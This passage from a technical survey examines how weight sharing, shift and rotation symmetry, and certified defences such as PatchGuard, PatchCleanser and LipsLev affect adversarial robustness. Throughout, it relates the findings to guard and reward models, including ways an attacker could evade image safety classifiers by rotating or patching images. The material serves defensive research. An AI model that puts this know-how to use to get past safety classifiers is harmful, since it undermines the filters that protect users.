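The shifted copies of even one random vector span all 2,000 dimensions. But every shifted copy of a wave is a combination of the same sine and cosine, so shifting a wave adds no dimensions. Singla and colleagues tentatively conclude that invariance reduces robustness when it adds dimensions and so reduces the margin. To separate the effect of the margin from that of the number of dimensions, they gave all the random vectors in a class a shared component, which widened the margin without removing any dimensions. With n = 200, increasing this component from 0 to 0.3 raised the distance needed to fool a fully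 connected network from 0.060 to 0.170, close to the 0.181 for n = 50. The margin therefore predicted robustness better than the number of dimensions did.

The linear theorem doesn't explain why the convolutional network did better on waves, because every wave has a mean of zero and a shift-invariant linear classifier couldn't separate the two classes. The trained network must have used a nonlinear property that shifting leaves unchanged, probably one related to the number of cycles. Invariance reduces the margin when shifting changes the feature that best separates the examples and the network instead uses one that separates them only narrowly, such as mean brightness. It can increase the margin when the classes differ clearly in a feature that shifting preserves and the network learns to use that feature.

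Invariance also protects against an attacker who can only shift the image. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tested every shift of up to six pixels in each direction and counted an image as correct only if the model classified every shifted version correctly. The relative drop in accuracy was at most about 2% for vision transformers redesigned to be almost shift-invariant, and 14% to 25% for the ordinary versions. However, robustness to shifts can conflict with robustness to small pixel changes. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves this for a constructed task in which one pixel is especially informative. A classifier that relies on that pixel resists small changes to all pixels, but an attacker can defeat it by moving the pixel elsewhere. A classifier that ignores the places the pixel could move to resists that attack but is vulnerable to small changes to all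 pixels.

Most reward models and guard models aren't shift-invariant, because transformers receive information about position, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. The closest case is an activation probe that averages the hidden representations of all tokens before applying a linear layer. One revealing token in a text of 1,000 tokens contributes only a thousandth of the average, so small changes to the other 999 could cancel it out. However, an attacker can change the hidden representations only by changing the words, so this attack may be much harder on text than on images.

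### Small filters and high frequencies

We can describe any image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves vary gradually across the image, while high-frequency waves alternate over a few pixels. The changes that fool convolutional networks tend to contain a lot of high-frequency energy. Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) argue in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* that small filters are one cause.

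Caro and colleagues' argument uses the Fourier uncertainty principle, which says that a filter covering few positions must spread over many frequencies. On a ring of eight positions, for example, a filter that averages all eight contains only the constant component. A filter that averages three neighbours has about 14% of its energy in waves with two or more cycles around the ring, and a filter that covers a single position has 62.5%. They extend the argument to linear networks with several convolutional layers, using the fact that the combined filter's strength at each frequency is the product of the layers' strengths there. Their inequalities limit how much energy can stay at low frequencies but don't determine which features training will select, so the claim about trained networks depends on experiments.

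Caro and colleagues trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and analysed the changes that fooled them. The changes that fooled convolutional networks with small filters contained more high-frequency energy than those that fooled convolutional networks with filters as large as the image. Locally connected networks with equally small filters showed much less of this bias towards high frequencies, so it seems to require both locality and weight sharing. Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024) compared five datasets in a later version, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, and found a different pattern on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contain little useful high-frequency information. They also varied the filter width from 3 to 32 pixels and found that networks with wider filters learned less high-frequency content. Filter size had a stronger effect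 with three hidden layers than with one.

Another experiment tested whether the bias affects which features a network learns. The researchers added a faint pattern to every training and test image in CIFAR-10, with a different pattern for each class. When the patterns were high-frequency, a three-layer linear network with small convolutional filters reached 98.5% accuracy. The locally connected network reached 54.7%, and the fully connected network and the one with full-size filters about 41%, roughly what such networks score without any added pattern. When the patterns were low-frequency, all four reached 100%. Small shared filters thus made the network much more likely to learn a faint high-frequency cue, which an attacker could then imitate. (Small receptive fields also have an advantage, since they make some guarantees against altered patches possible.)

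Vision transformers showed less of this bias. Caro and colleagues compared them with a ResNet whose training they stopped at a similar accuracy, about 80%. The changes that fooled the transformers had more of their energy at low frequencies than those that fooled the ResNet. Giving each patch its own input weights, instead of sharing weights across patches, reduced the high-frequency share further. But the transformers were still easy to fool. An attack with 1,000 steps, which could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, succeeded on 99.7% to 100% of images on each of the 18 networks tested.

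This doesn't necessarily contradict Singla and colleagues' finding that transformers are more robust. An attack that nearly always succeeds can't show which network would have withstood a weaker one. Fooling transformers may take somewhat larger changes, but in these experiments they were not robust to changes that people would barely notice.

### The law of robustness

Weight sharing also reduces the number of parameters, which could affect robustness in a different way. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of any model that fits noisy training data too closely. For n examples with d numbers each and a model with p parameters, the bound is, up to logarithmic factors,

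Lipschitz constant ≥ (ε/σ)·√(nd/p)

Here σ² is the amount of noise in the labels, and ε is how far the training error is below σ². With 10,000 examples of 100 numbers each, √(nd/p) is 10 for a model with 10,000 parameters and 1 for a model with a million. About n parameters are generally enough to fit n examples, but fitting them with a smooth function takes about nd.

The proof first bounds the probability that a single function with Lipschitz constant L fits all n random labels, which is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so the probability that at least one of them fits the labels is at most about e^(p − nd/L²). This probability is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

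The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on most inputs. Gaussian data have this property, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.
- The labels contain noise that no function of the input could predict.
- The model's training error is below the noise level, so it has memorised some of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training earlier could avoid the law's conclusion.
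- The model's output depends smoothly on its parameters, and the parameters aren't extremely large.

Bubeck and Sellke's law gives no bound for the convolutional layer in the earlier comparison. They count a shared weight as one parameter, so the layer has only 3 parameters for 1,000 inputs. A network that small can't memorise noise in thousands of labels, as the third assumption requires. If the law did apply, the bound would be √(998,000/3), or about 577, times higher for the convolutional layer than for the fully connected layer, which has 998,000 weights, and convolution would seem much less robust. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) includes a proof that fitting below the noise level requires a number of parameters that grows with nε², apart from logarithmic factors.

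Practical convolutional networks have many filters and layers, so they can have as many parameters as a fully connected network. With the same number of parameters p, the law gives nearly the same bound for both, because the number of positions that share a weight affects the bound only logarithmically. The law is therefore a reason to avoid memorising noise with too few parameters, but not to avoid weight sharing.

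A low bound doesn't guarantee robustness either. Peter cites work on models with fixed random features that stay sensitive to small changes however many parameters they have. The factor d also depends on isoperimetry. Without that assumption, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) obtains a bound of order √(n/p). Peter shows that the original rate still holds under some weaker assumptions, including when the examples form a Markov chain, in which each input depends on the previous one.

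Bubeck and Sellke also compared the law with experiments on MNIST, though they stressed that this was highly speculative. Networks trained to resist attacks became robust with between 200,000 and 3 million parameters, and the law suggests that at least 1 to 10 million are needed. This prediction depends on an estimate of the data's effective dimension, which is much lower than the number of pixels. For ImageNet, the same reasoning suggests at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, more than the robustly trained networks of 2021 had.

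For safety classifiers, another problem with bounding the Lipschitz constant is that the constant, like the margin, depends on the scale of the score. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) avoid this by using the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. They prove, for a finite set of possible classifiers and under similar assumptions, that if a classifier fits noisy labels too closely, this average distance is at most on the order of √(p/(nd)) when d is large. Here p is the logarithm of the number of possible classifiers, which plays the role of the parameter count. A large average distance again requires p to be around nd. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the average distance increased with network width. Even when the average is large, some inputs can still lie very close to the boundary.

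Reward models meet at least one of the law's assumptions, since annotators disagree and preference labels are noisy. It is unclear whether text satisfies isoperimetry, but even if it does, large reward models probably have enough parameters. With 8 billion parameters, 100,000 comparisons and an effective dimension of 4,096, √(nd/p) is only about 0.23, and it would take an effective dimension of 80,000 to raise it to 1. A shortage of parameters is therefore unlikely to be the main reason a reward model of this size is easy to fool.

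## Controlled comparisons of image networks

An ordinary convolutional network is equivariant to shifts but not to rotations, so tilting a photograph by a few degrees can change the label the network assigns. Researchers have built networks that share weights across orientations as well as positions, and some have compared them with ordinary networks of the same size. These comparisons change little apart from the weight sharing, and they can test its effect on robustness to attacks that rotate or shift the whole image and to attacks that alter individual pixels.

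### Rotation-equivariant networks under attack

A group-equivariant convolutional network (G-CNN) applies every filter in four orientations, 90 degrees apart. If the image rotates by 90 degrees, the filter responses rotate with it and change places among the four orientations, so the network doesn't have to learn each orientation separately. In *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018) compared G-CNNs, harmonic networks and oriented response networks with ordinary convolutional networks. Harmonic networks use filters built from circular waves and are equivariant to rotation by any angle, while oriented response networks rotate their filters during the convolution. The MNIST networks all had about 34,000 parameters, and the two CIFAR-10 networks had 2.6 million each. For ImageNet, the researchers used an oriented response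 network that its developers had already trained.

The attacks rotated each image by up to 10 degrees and shifted it by up to 3 pixels. Another attack bent the image locally, using a distortion designed to push the network towards a particular wrong label. The table gives the percentage of attacks that changed a correct label.

| Images and network | Rotation | Shift | Both | Local bending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
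| MNIST, ordinary | 1.2 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 92.6 |
| MNIST, G-CNN | 0.9 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 80.1 |
| MNIST, harmonic | 4.8 | 17.6 | 20.5 | 77.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNet | 77.9 | 88.8 | 88.4 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10, G-CNN version | 52.1 | 66.5 | 70.1 | 83.1 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet | 6.5 | 3.4 | 6.8 | not tested |
| ImageNet, oriented response | 5.4 | 4.3 | 5.7 | not tested |

The G-CNNs resisted rotations and shifts better than the ordinary networks. Their symmetry covers only quarter turns exactly, so their design didn't guarantee an advantage at 10 degrees. The harmonic network's symmetry covers every angle, yet rotations fooled it four times as often as the ordinary network. Equivariant layers evidently don't guarantee a stable final label.

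These rates are averages over the rotations and shifts tried, so an attacker who picked the best one for each image would succeed more often. The CIFAR-10 rates are also suspiciously high. If only 11% of small shifts leave a network's labels unchanged, it is doing about as well as guessing among ten classes. Dumont and colleagues found that birds were the one class whose labels rarely changed, and suggested that the network had learned unusually stable features for birds. But a network that labelled nearly every transformed image a bird would produce the same pattern, which would point to a problem in how the researchers prepared the images. The MNIST and ImageNet results look more trustworthy, and their gains were at most a few percentage points.

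Dumont and colleagues also tried two attacks that alter pixels. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel once, by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the network's loss. DeepFool looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the network's label. In almost every case, these attacks completely fooled the networks, whether or not the networks were rotation-equivariant.

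### A claim of robustness to altered pixels

*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* reports that rotation and scale equivariance help against altered pixels. Its main designs replace only the first layer of a 4- or 10-layer convolutional network. The parallel design sends the image through both an ordinary branch and a G-CNN branch, and one version adds a third branch that processes resized copies. The network then joins the branches' outputs and continues with ordinary layers. The cascaded design applies the different kinds of layer in sequence.

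The researchers attacked these networks with FGSM and with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the FGSM step. On CIFAR-100, when PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.01 of the brightness range, the ordinary network's accuracy was 2.5%. Adding a rotation branch raised this to 24.7%, a scale branch to 21.3%, and both together to 29.6%. With a limit of 0.04, the best design's accuracy was 6.0%.

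A ten-layer network in which every convolutional layer was rotation-equivariant did much better on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under PGD was 65.0% at a perturbation limit of 0.01 and 52.4% at 0.03. An ordinary network reached 67.0% and 54.0% after adversarial training, in which a network learns to correctly label adversarial examples generated during training. The equivariant network came within two percentage points of those figures without adversarial training, which would be impressive if the result held up.

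But the paper's theory doesn't explain this. The main theorem concerns the gradient of the margin, which measures how quickly the margin changes as the pixels change. In an equivariant network, this gradient has the same length at every rotated copy of an image. Dividing the margin by the largest gradient nearby estimates how much the image can change before its label does, so this estimate is also the same for every copy. But it can be small for all of them. The shift-invariant classifier for the white and black dots, for example, has the same gradient everywhere, yet a tiny change to an image makes it misclassify.

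A second theorem states that the network's gradients vary less along the symmetry than in other directions. Quarter turns of an image have no small steps between them, so for this symmetry every small change lies in the unprotected directions. The theorems also assume that the whole network is equivariant, which isn't true of the parallel designs because they have an ordinary branch and ordinary later layers.

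One of the paper's experiments also casts doubt on symmetry as the explanation. A variant that combined the outputs of the same three branches as a weighted sum, instead of keeping them separate, lost almost all its accuracy under PGD at the higher limits, as did the cascaded design. Both networks also contain equivariant layers, so the robustness must depend on something else in the design as well.

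The researchers trained each network with five random seeds and found little variation between them. But they don't report matching the networks' parameter counts, and they acknowledge that they didn't measure how much computation the equivariant layers require. They also used standard attacks and adapted none of them to these architectures. FGSM and PGD follow the network's gradients, so if an architecture makes its gradients uninformative, the search can stall even when adversarial examples are close by. PGD succeeded more often than FGSM, as it should, so the gradients carried some information. More random starts and attacks that don't use gradients would show whether PGD had missed easier ways to fool the network.

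The paper also reports attacks on images from CIFAR-10C, which adds 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and noise, to CIFAR-10. At a limit of 0.01, average accuracy was 7.3% for the ordinary network, 13.6% with a rotation branch and 3.0% with both rotation and scale branches. The design with both branches had resisted attacks best on clean images, but it did worse than the ordinary network on corrupted ones. At 0.04, every design scored below 0.3%. These figures appear to combine corruption with an attack, so they don't measure how well the networks handle corruption alone.

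### More rotation, less resistance to altered pixels

In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) trained ordinary convolutional networks and G-CNNs on randomly rotated images, keeping each architecture fixed while raising the maximum rotation from 0 to 180 degrees in 30-degree steps. Training with larger rotations made both kinds of network more stable under rotation but easier to fool with PGD. For an ordinary network trained on all rotations, changes of only 2/255 per pixel altered more than half of the predicted labels.

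Conversely, adversarial training with larger pixel changes made networks less stable under rotation. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for VGG16, an ordinary convolutional network. The rotated images could have any orientation, and PGD could change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 0.03.

| Training | Unaltered images | Rotated images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.05% |
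| With rotations | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Adversarial, with rotations | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| Adversarial, then with rotations | 85.5% | 84.0% | 0.00% |
| With rotations, then adversarial | 81.0% | 33.2% | 45.8% |

Training first for robustness to rotations and then to pixel changes, or the reverse, left the network with only the second kind. Training for both at once gave it some of each, but accuracy on unaltered images fell to 54.6%. Kamath and colleagues got a better compromise by training with rotations first, then increasing the rotations and the permitted pixel changes together in steps. That network's accuracy was 66.6% on unaltered images, 63.0% on rotated images and 37.2% under PGD attack.

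They also prove a trade-off, for artificial data, between accuracy on shifted examples and accuracy under attack. Each example has one number, x₀, that equals the correct label (+1 or −1) with probability p, and many other numbers that each give a very weak hint about the label. Together, the hints allow an accuracy of at least 97%. The transformation shifts the hints around and leaves x₀ unchanged. An attacker can reverse all the hints with tiny changes, so a classifier that relies on them is accurate but fragile. If p = 0.9, the theorem implies that a classifier with 95% accuracy on shifted examples has at most about 89% accuracy under attack.

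However, a classifier that looks only at x₀ is perfectly shift-invariant, and small changes can't fool it. It scores 90% both on shifted examples and under attack. The theorem therefore shows that high accuracy on shifted data can require fragile features, not that invariance itself makes a classifier fragile. Singla and colleagues' results suggest the same reading, since how much invariance reduced the margin depended on which features remained available.

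These findings are compatible with an advantage for built-in symmetry. Kamath and colleagues mainly compare versions of the same architecture trained on different rotations, whereas *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* compares different architectures without rotated training data. Its fully equivariant network kept 52.4% accuracy at about the limit on pixel changes where the VGG16 scored 0.05% with ordinary training and 44.9% with adversarial training. If both papers measure pixel changes on the same scale, four-way rotational symmetry achieved more than adversarial training did for the VGG16. Given Dumont and colleagues' result, a stronger attack is also needed to confirm this.

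Training networks to resist both pixel changes and spatial changes (rotations and shifts) remains difficult. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) tested defences against each kind of change and against combinations of them. Its best joint defence did worse than specialised models in all but one setting.

### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

The tests by Singla and colleagues and by Caro and colleagues don't settle whether vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. A weak attack can favour whichever network has gradients that are less useful to the attacker, while a very strong attack fools every network. A fair test would report the smallest change to the image that fools each network, or accuracy at several attack strengths.

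A controlled comparison would also have to match how the networks are trained. Developers often train vision transformers with more data, heavier augmentation (training on altered copies of each image) and different optimisers, and any of these could change robustness. The earlier tests controlled for pretraining data or for accuracy, but it is hard to control for everything at once, because matching the networks' accuracy can mean training one of them for less time.

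The dispute matters for reward models and guard models mainly because most of them are transformers, so they would already benefit if attention itself made networks robust. These comparisons don't isolate attention well enough to show that it does.

### Built-in symmetry and rotated training data

Developers can also teach a symmetry through augmentation. *GC-LIF* (2026) compares the two approaches on five image sets. When the test images included quarter turns, ordinary convolutional networks trained only on upright images lost 19 to 59 percentage points of accuracy. Training on rotated images recovered much of the loss. G-CNNs trained only on upright images still had higher average accuracy on all five sets than ordinary networks trained with rotations, though the difference wasn't statistically clear on two of the sets.

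The largest losses were on datasets of written characters, where orientation carries the most information. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, so a network built to ignore orientation cannot tell them apart.

Part of a G-CNN's advantage may come from extra computation on each test image. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) found that an ordinary network with augmentation never reached the accuracy of an equivariant network. But the equivariant network's final layer effectively averaged over all the transformed versions of the input, while the ordinary network processed each test input once. The paper concludes that the accuracy gap depends on this difference. A developer could give an ordinary network the same advantage by averaging its outputs over several rotated copies of each image.

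Better training can also outperform a specialized architecture on the transformations that architecture was designed to handle. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, trained networks with a penalty for giving different outputs to transformed copies of an image. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the error rate under the worst-case rotation and shift by 20% in relative terms, and the resulting networks did better than hand-designed equivariant ones.

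### Whether the advantage survives at scale

If building a symmetry into a network only saves training data, it should matter less as data become plentiful. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, using simulated collisions between rigid objects. The networks were given the objects' shapes and their positions at two moments, and predicted their positions at the next. Rotating the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, rotates the correct answer in the same way. The researchers compared a standard transformer with one that was equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections in three dimensions. The two were otherwise similar, in that both used attention, ignored the order of their tokens and moved each object as a rigid whole.

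With a fixed computing budget, the equivariant transformer had lower error than the standard transformer, and the gap widened as the training set shrank. Augmentation closed this gap when the standard transformer was trained for thousands of passes through a small dataset, with a new random transformation on each pass.

With practically unlimited data, augmentation made no difference, because the standard transformer never saw the same example twice anyway. The equivariant transformer still had about half the error. For a budget of C arithmetic operations, the best achievable errors followed these fitted curves:

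standard: 1.03/C^0.268  equivariant: 0.14/C^0.236

The standard transformer's error is about 2.3 times as large at C = 10¹⁶ and 1.8 times as large at C = 10¹⁹. The ratio appears to shrink, but the exponents are uncertain enough that it could be constant. The largest budget was about a million times smaller than those of the largest language models at the time, so extrapolating either curve that far would be little more than a guess.

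C is also a theoretical count, so two models with the same C could differ as much as tenfold in actual training time, partly because the equivariant transformer performs many small operations that graphics processors handle inefficiently. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) notes that equivariant networks can be 10 to 100 times slower than ordinary ones, although less optimised code accounts for some of this. A model that halves the error at equal C might therefore have no advantage when both models are trained for the same amount of time.

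Other studies disagree about whether built-in equivariance still matters in larger models. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2026) found that it mattered even more in larger models that predict the forces between atoms. But *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes a move towards augmentation in large generative models, because it gives similar performance more simply and efficiently. The best-known example is AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure, which dropped the built-in equivariance of AlphaFold2. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, calls for more side-by-side comparisons of equivariance and augmentation.

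Augmentation usually leaves a network's symmetry slightly imperfect. In *Exact SO(3)-Equivariant Isotropic Kernels for Rotation-Robust Neural Dynamics* (2026), augmentation reduced one network's departure from exact equivariance by 45%, while equivariant networks had almost none. But the practical effect was small. Across 1,000 rotations, that network's prediction error rose by at most 1.41% without augmentation and 0.27% with it.

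For a classifier that checks every message or image on a large service, such a small imperfection may be worth accepting in exchange for faster predictions. In *On the Role of Rotation Equivariance in Monocular 2D-to-3D Human Pose Lifting* (2026), augmentation tripled a network's training time, from 11 to 34 seconds per pass over the data, but each prediction still took 0.39 milliseconds, compared with 4.28 and 14.38 milliseconds for two fully equivariant networks.

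### From rotated images to safety classifiers

These results apply most directly to classifiers that block images. Someone could rotate a forbidden picture before uploading it, and either rotation equivariance or training on rotated images would make that less likely to work. Dumont and colleagues' results give little reason to expect either method to protect as well against altered pixels, and Kamath and colleagues' evidence suggests that training on rotations could make pixel attacks easier.

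Text has no close equivalent of rotation. A quarter turn is the same operation on every image, but a rewording that preserves the meaning of one sentence can change the meaning of another. Developers can train a guard model on paraphrases and misspellings, but it is much harder to build a layer that treats all of them alike. We can't learn from image experiments whether such training would make the model more vulnerable to other edits. In images, a built-in symmetry protects at best against the transformations it covers, so developers need to test the model separately on every other kind of change an attacker could make.

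## Guarantees against small local changes

A certificate is a proof that every attack within a stated set of changes will fail, including attacks nobody has tried. One way to get a certificate is to build the network so that a small local change can affect only a small part of its calculation. Researchers have tried this against altered patches in images and altered characters in text. They usually report certified accuracy, the percentage of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

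### Limiting what a patch can reach

An adversarial patch is a small region in which the attacker can set every pixel to any value, like a sticker on a road sign. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) studied why such patches defeat ordinary convolutional networks and used the answer to design a defence. Their main example was ResNet-50, which computes a grid of local features. Each feature gives every class a score, and the network averages the scores. Each feature's receptive field is 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the whole image, so a patch anywhere in the image can affect most of the grid. Patches covering 3% of an ImageNet photograph raised the share of features that favoured a wrong class from 60% to 84%, and the network mislabelled 99.9% of the images. The patches also tended to produce extremely large scores for the wrong class, which dominated the average.

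PatchGuard uses BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 in which smaller filters shrink each receptive field to 17 by 17 pixels. Along each side of the grid, the number of features a patch can affect is then at most

w = ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

where p is the width of the patch, r is the width of a receptive field, s is the distance between neighbouring receptive fields (the stride), and the brackets mean rounding up. A receptive field overlaps the patch if its first pixel lies anywhere from r − 1 pixels before the patch to the patch's last pixel. That makes p + r − 1 possible starting points, and only one in every s of them begins a receptive field. A 32-pixel patch covers about 2% of a 224-by-224 image, and with a stride of 8 it gives (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6. The patch can therefore affect at most 36 of BagNet's 676 features, or about 5%.

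Those 36 features could still decide the result if their scores were large enough. PatchGuard therefore replaces the average with robust masking. For each class, it sets negative scores to zero, removes the 6-by-6 window with the highest total, and adds up the remaining scores.

To see why this works, suppose an image has a row of six features and a patch can corrupt any two neighbours. In the clean image, every feature gives the right class 4 points, and a wrong class gets 1, 1, 4, 1, 1 and 1. Under plain addition the right class wins by 24 to 9, but an attacker could reverse that by raising one of the wrong class's scores to 100. Robust masking would delete that score. If the attacker chose smaller scores to avoid deletion, the mask would delete a pair worth at least as much instead. Either way, the wrong class keeps no more than it had outside the corrupted pair, which is at most 7 points.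 The right class can lose 8 points to the patch and another 8 to the mask, but it still keeps at least 8, so no patch can change the label.

The proof also uses the fact that the corrupted features are neighbours. Suppose 11 features vote and every third vote is wrong, so that the right class leads by 8 to 3. An attacker who could choose which three votes to change would win by 6 to 5. But a patch that reaches three neighbouring features always covers one whose vote is already wrong, so it can change only two correct votes, and the right class still wins by 6 to 5.

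### What small receptive fields cost

Against the 32-pixel patch on ImageNet, PatchGuard had a certified accuracy of 26.0%, and it labelled 54.6% of unaltered images correctly. An ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 76.1% of unaltered images correctly, and BagNet without masking labelled 56.5% correctly. Nearly all the loss of accuracy on unaltered images therefore came from BagNet's small receptive fields.

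Smaller receptive fields don't always raise certified accuracy, because a network has to classify an image correctly before anyone can certify it. Xiang and colleagues compared three sizes on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the image:

| Width of receptive field | Features a patch can affect | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
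| 33 pixels | 8 by 8 | 96.3% | 86.0% |
| 17 pixels | 6 by 6 | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| 9 pixels | 5 by 5 | 91.8% | 82.8% |

The best receptive field size also depends on the patch. On CIFAR-10, with patches covering 6.2% of the image, certified accuracy was 20.6% for the widest receptive field, 26.8% for the middle one and 37.5% for the narrowest.

Further training raised BagNet's certified accuracy on ImageNet from 13.3% to 26.0% without any change to its architecture. During this training, Xiang and colleagues hid the region with the most evidence for the correct class, so that the model learned to use the rest of the image.

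An image safety classifier may have only two labels, and PatchGuard did much better on a two-class task. It classified 97.5% of cat and dog photographs correctly, with a certified accuracy of 91.4%. However, cats and dogs have features such as fur and ears that are recognisable in small regions, while the harm in a picture can depend on how distant parts relate, such as an innocent photograph and a threatening caption. A network that adds up evidence from 17-pixel squares can't represent that relation well.

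### Covering the patch instead

PatchCleanser, a 2022 defence, works with any network. It classifies the image repeatedly, each time with a mask over a different part, so that at least one mask hides the patch wherever it is. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), PatchCleanser had 83.9% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images and 62.1% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image. This certified accuracy is higher than PatchGuard's accuracy on unaltered images.

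The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Suppose it does, and an attacker then adds a patch. If every singly masked copy gets the same label as the full image, that label must be correct, because one of the masks hides the patch. If some copy gets a different label, PatchCleanser applies every mask to that copy as well, and accepts its label only if the label stays the same each time. A wrong label fails this check because one of the second masks hides the patch, while the correct label passes when the first mask already hides it.

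PatchCleanser takes far more computation than PatchGuard, which needs one pass through the network. Checking 36 masks alone and in pairs takes 36 + 630 = 666 passes. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) propose a faster method that applies only one mask at a time, using masks that together hide every possible patch position k times. They report up to 13.4% higher certified accuracy than PatchCleanser, with almost no loss on unaltered images.

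That would make CertMask one of the strongest recent defences, but its decision rule seems to leave a gap. If the masked copies disagree and one label appears exactly k times, CertMask returns that label, assuming it comes from the k copies in which a mask hides the patch. But an attacker could find a patch that changes the correct label A to B in exactly k of the copies where the patch is visible, and leaves A in all the others. The rule would then return B. Such a patch may be very hard to find, but a certificate has to rule it out, as PatchCleanser's second round of masks does.

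Masking also depends on the classifier's accuracy on masked images. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic signs with two normally trained networks. Training the networks on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. The researchers trained each network only once, but chance is unlikely to explain gains this large.

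All these figures come from certifying clean test images, but a classifier in use may receive an image that already contains a patch. PatchCleanser can recover the correct label from such an image, but *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that PatchCleanser can't certify that the label is correct. If the patch has changed the label, hiding it changes the label back, so the masked copies disagree and the certificate fails. MRCert checks combinations of up to four masks to distinguish clean images from patched ones. It reaches 35.1% certified accuracy on patched ImageNet images, for patches only 16 pixels wide. The extra masks can require a lot of computation, since 36 masks have 58,905 combinations of four.

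Restricting an image classifier's architecture can produce certificates, but masking gives much higher certified accuracy and works with any network, including vision transformers. PatchGuard's remaining advantage over masking is speed. It took 16.6 milliseconds per image, compared with 11.8 for an ordinary ResNet-50, which could matter to a service that checks every upload.

### Counting edits to a text

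Text has no pixels, so certificates for text need a different measure of how large a change is. One such measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. For example, "ocean" is at distance 1 from both "pcean" and "oceans".

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) introduced LipsLev, which bounds how much inserting, deleting or replacing one character can change the scores of a convolutional text classifier. The classifier converts each character into a list of numbers, slides filters along the text, sets negative results to zero, sums the results over all positions and uses the sums to compute a score for each class.

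Inserting a character moves everything after it one place to the right, and a fully connected network would process all of that later text differently. This architecture suits the problem because convolution is equivariant to shifts and the sum over positions is invariant to them, so the insertion changes the result only through the few filter windows that span it. Summing over positions made the classifier in the white-dot example easy to fool, but here it limits the effect of an edit.

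LipsLev multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers. If one layer can double a change and the next can triple it, the two together can multiply it by at most six, a general rule that Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove. To compare sequences of different lengths between layers, LipsLev uses a distance that charges the length of a vector for inserting or deleting it and the distance between two vectors for replacing one with the other. For a classifier with one convolutional layer, this gives

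G = M(E) · M(K) · ‖w_a − w_b‖

M(E) is the most that one edit can change the sequence of character vectors. M(K) is the sum of the sizes of the filter's weights, because the filter applies each weight to each character once. The last factor measures how much the final layer's weights for classes a and b differ. Setting negative results to zero can't enlarge a change, so that step adds no factor.

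If a classifier scores class a above class b by a margin of m, then up to m/G edits, rounded down, should not change its label from a to b. The smallest such limit over all rival classes is the *certified radius*. For example, suppose each character is represented by a single number between 0 and 1, so M(E) is at most 1. With the filter (1, 2, 1), M(K) is 4. If the final weights differ by 0.25, then G = 1 · 4 · 0.25 = 1, and a margin of 2.6 gives a certified radius of 2.

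The formula is sound for replacements, but it seems to underestimate the effect of some insertions. One example is a filter with 12 weights that alternate between 1 and −1, applied to a long text whose characters alternate between the values 1 and 0. Inserting one extra 0 puts the two halves of the text out of step, and the summed output falls by 15, although the bound M(E) · M(K) is only 12. The windows that span the insertion change both because they contain the new character and because their old characters have moved relative to one another. The formula appears to omit part of the second effect. A corrected constant would be larger, which would make the certified radii smaller.

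### Verified accuracy on news articles

Ordinary training makes G too large to be useful. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, normally trained classifiers were 86–89% accurate, but G ranged from about 129 to 2,850 and LipsLev verified none of their labels. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by that layer's constant during training, which keeps G at or below 1. This raised verified accuracy at one edit to 7–11%, but lowered overall accuracy to 63–67%. Penalizing large constants instead worked no better, because the classifiers either remained impossible to verify or gave nearly every sentence the same label.

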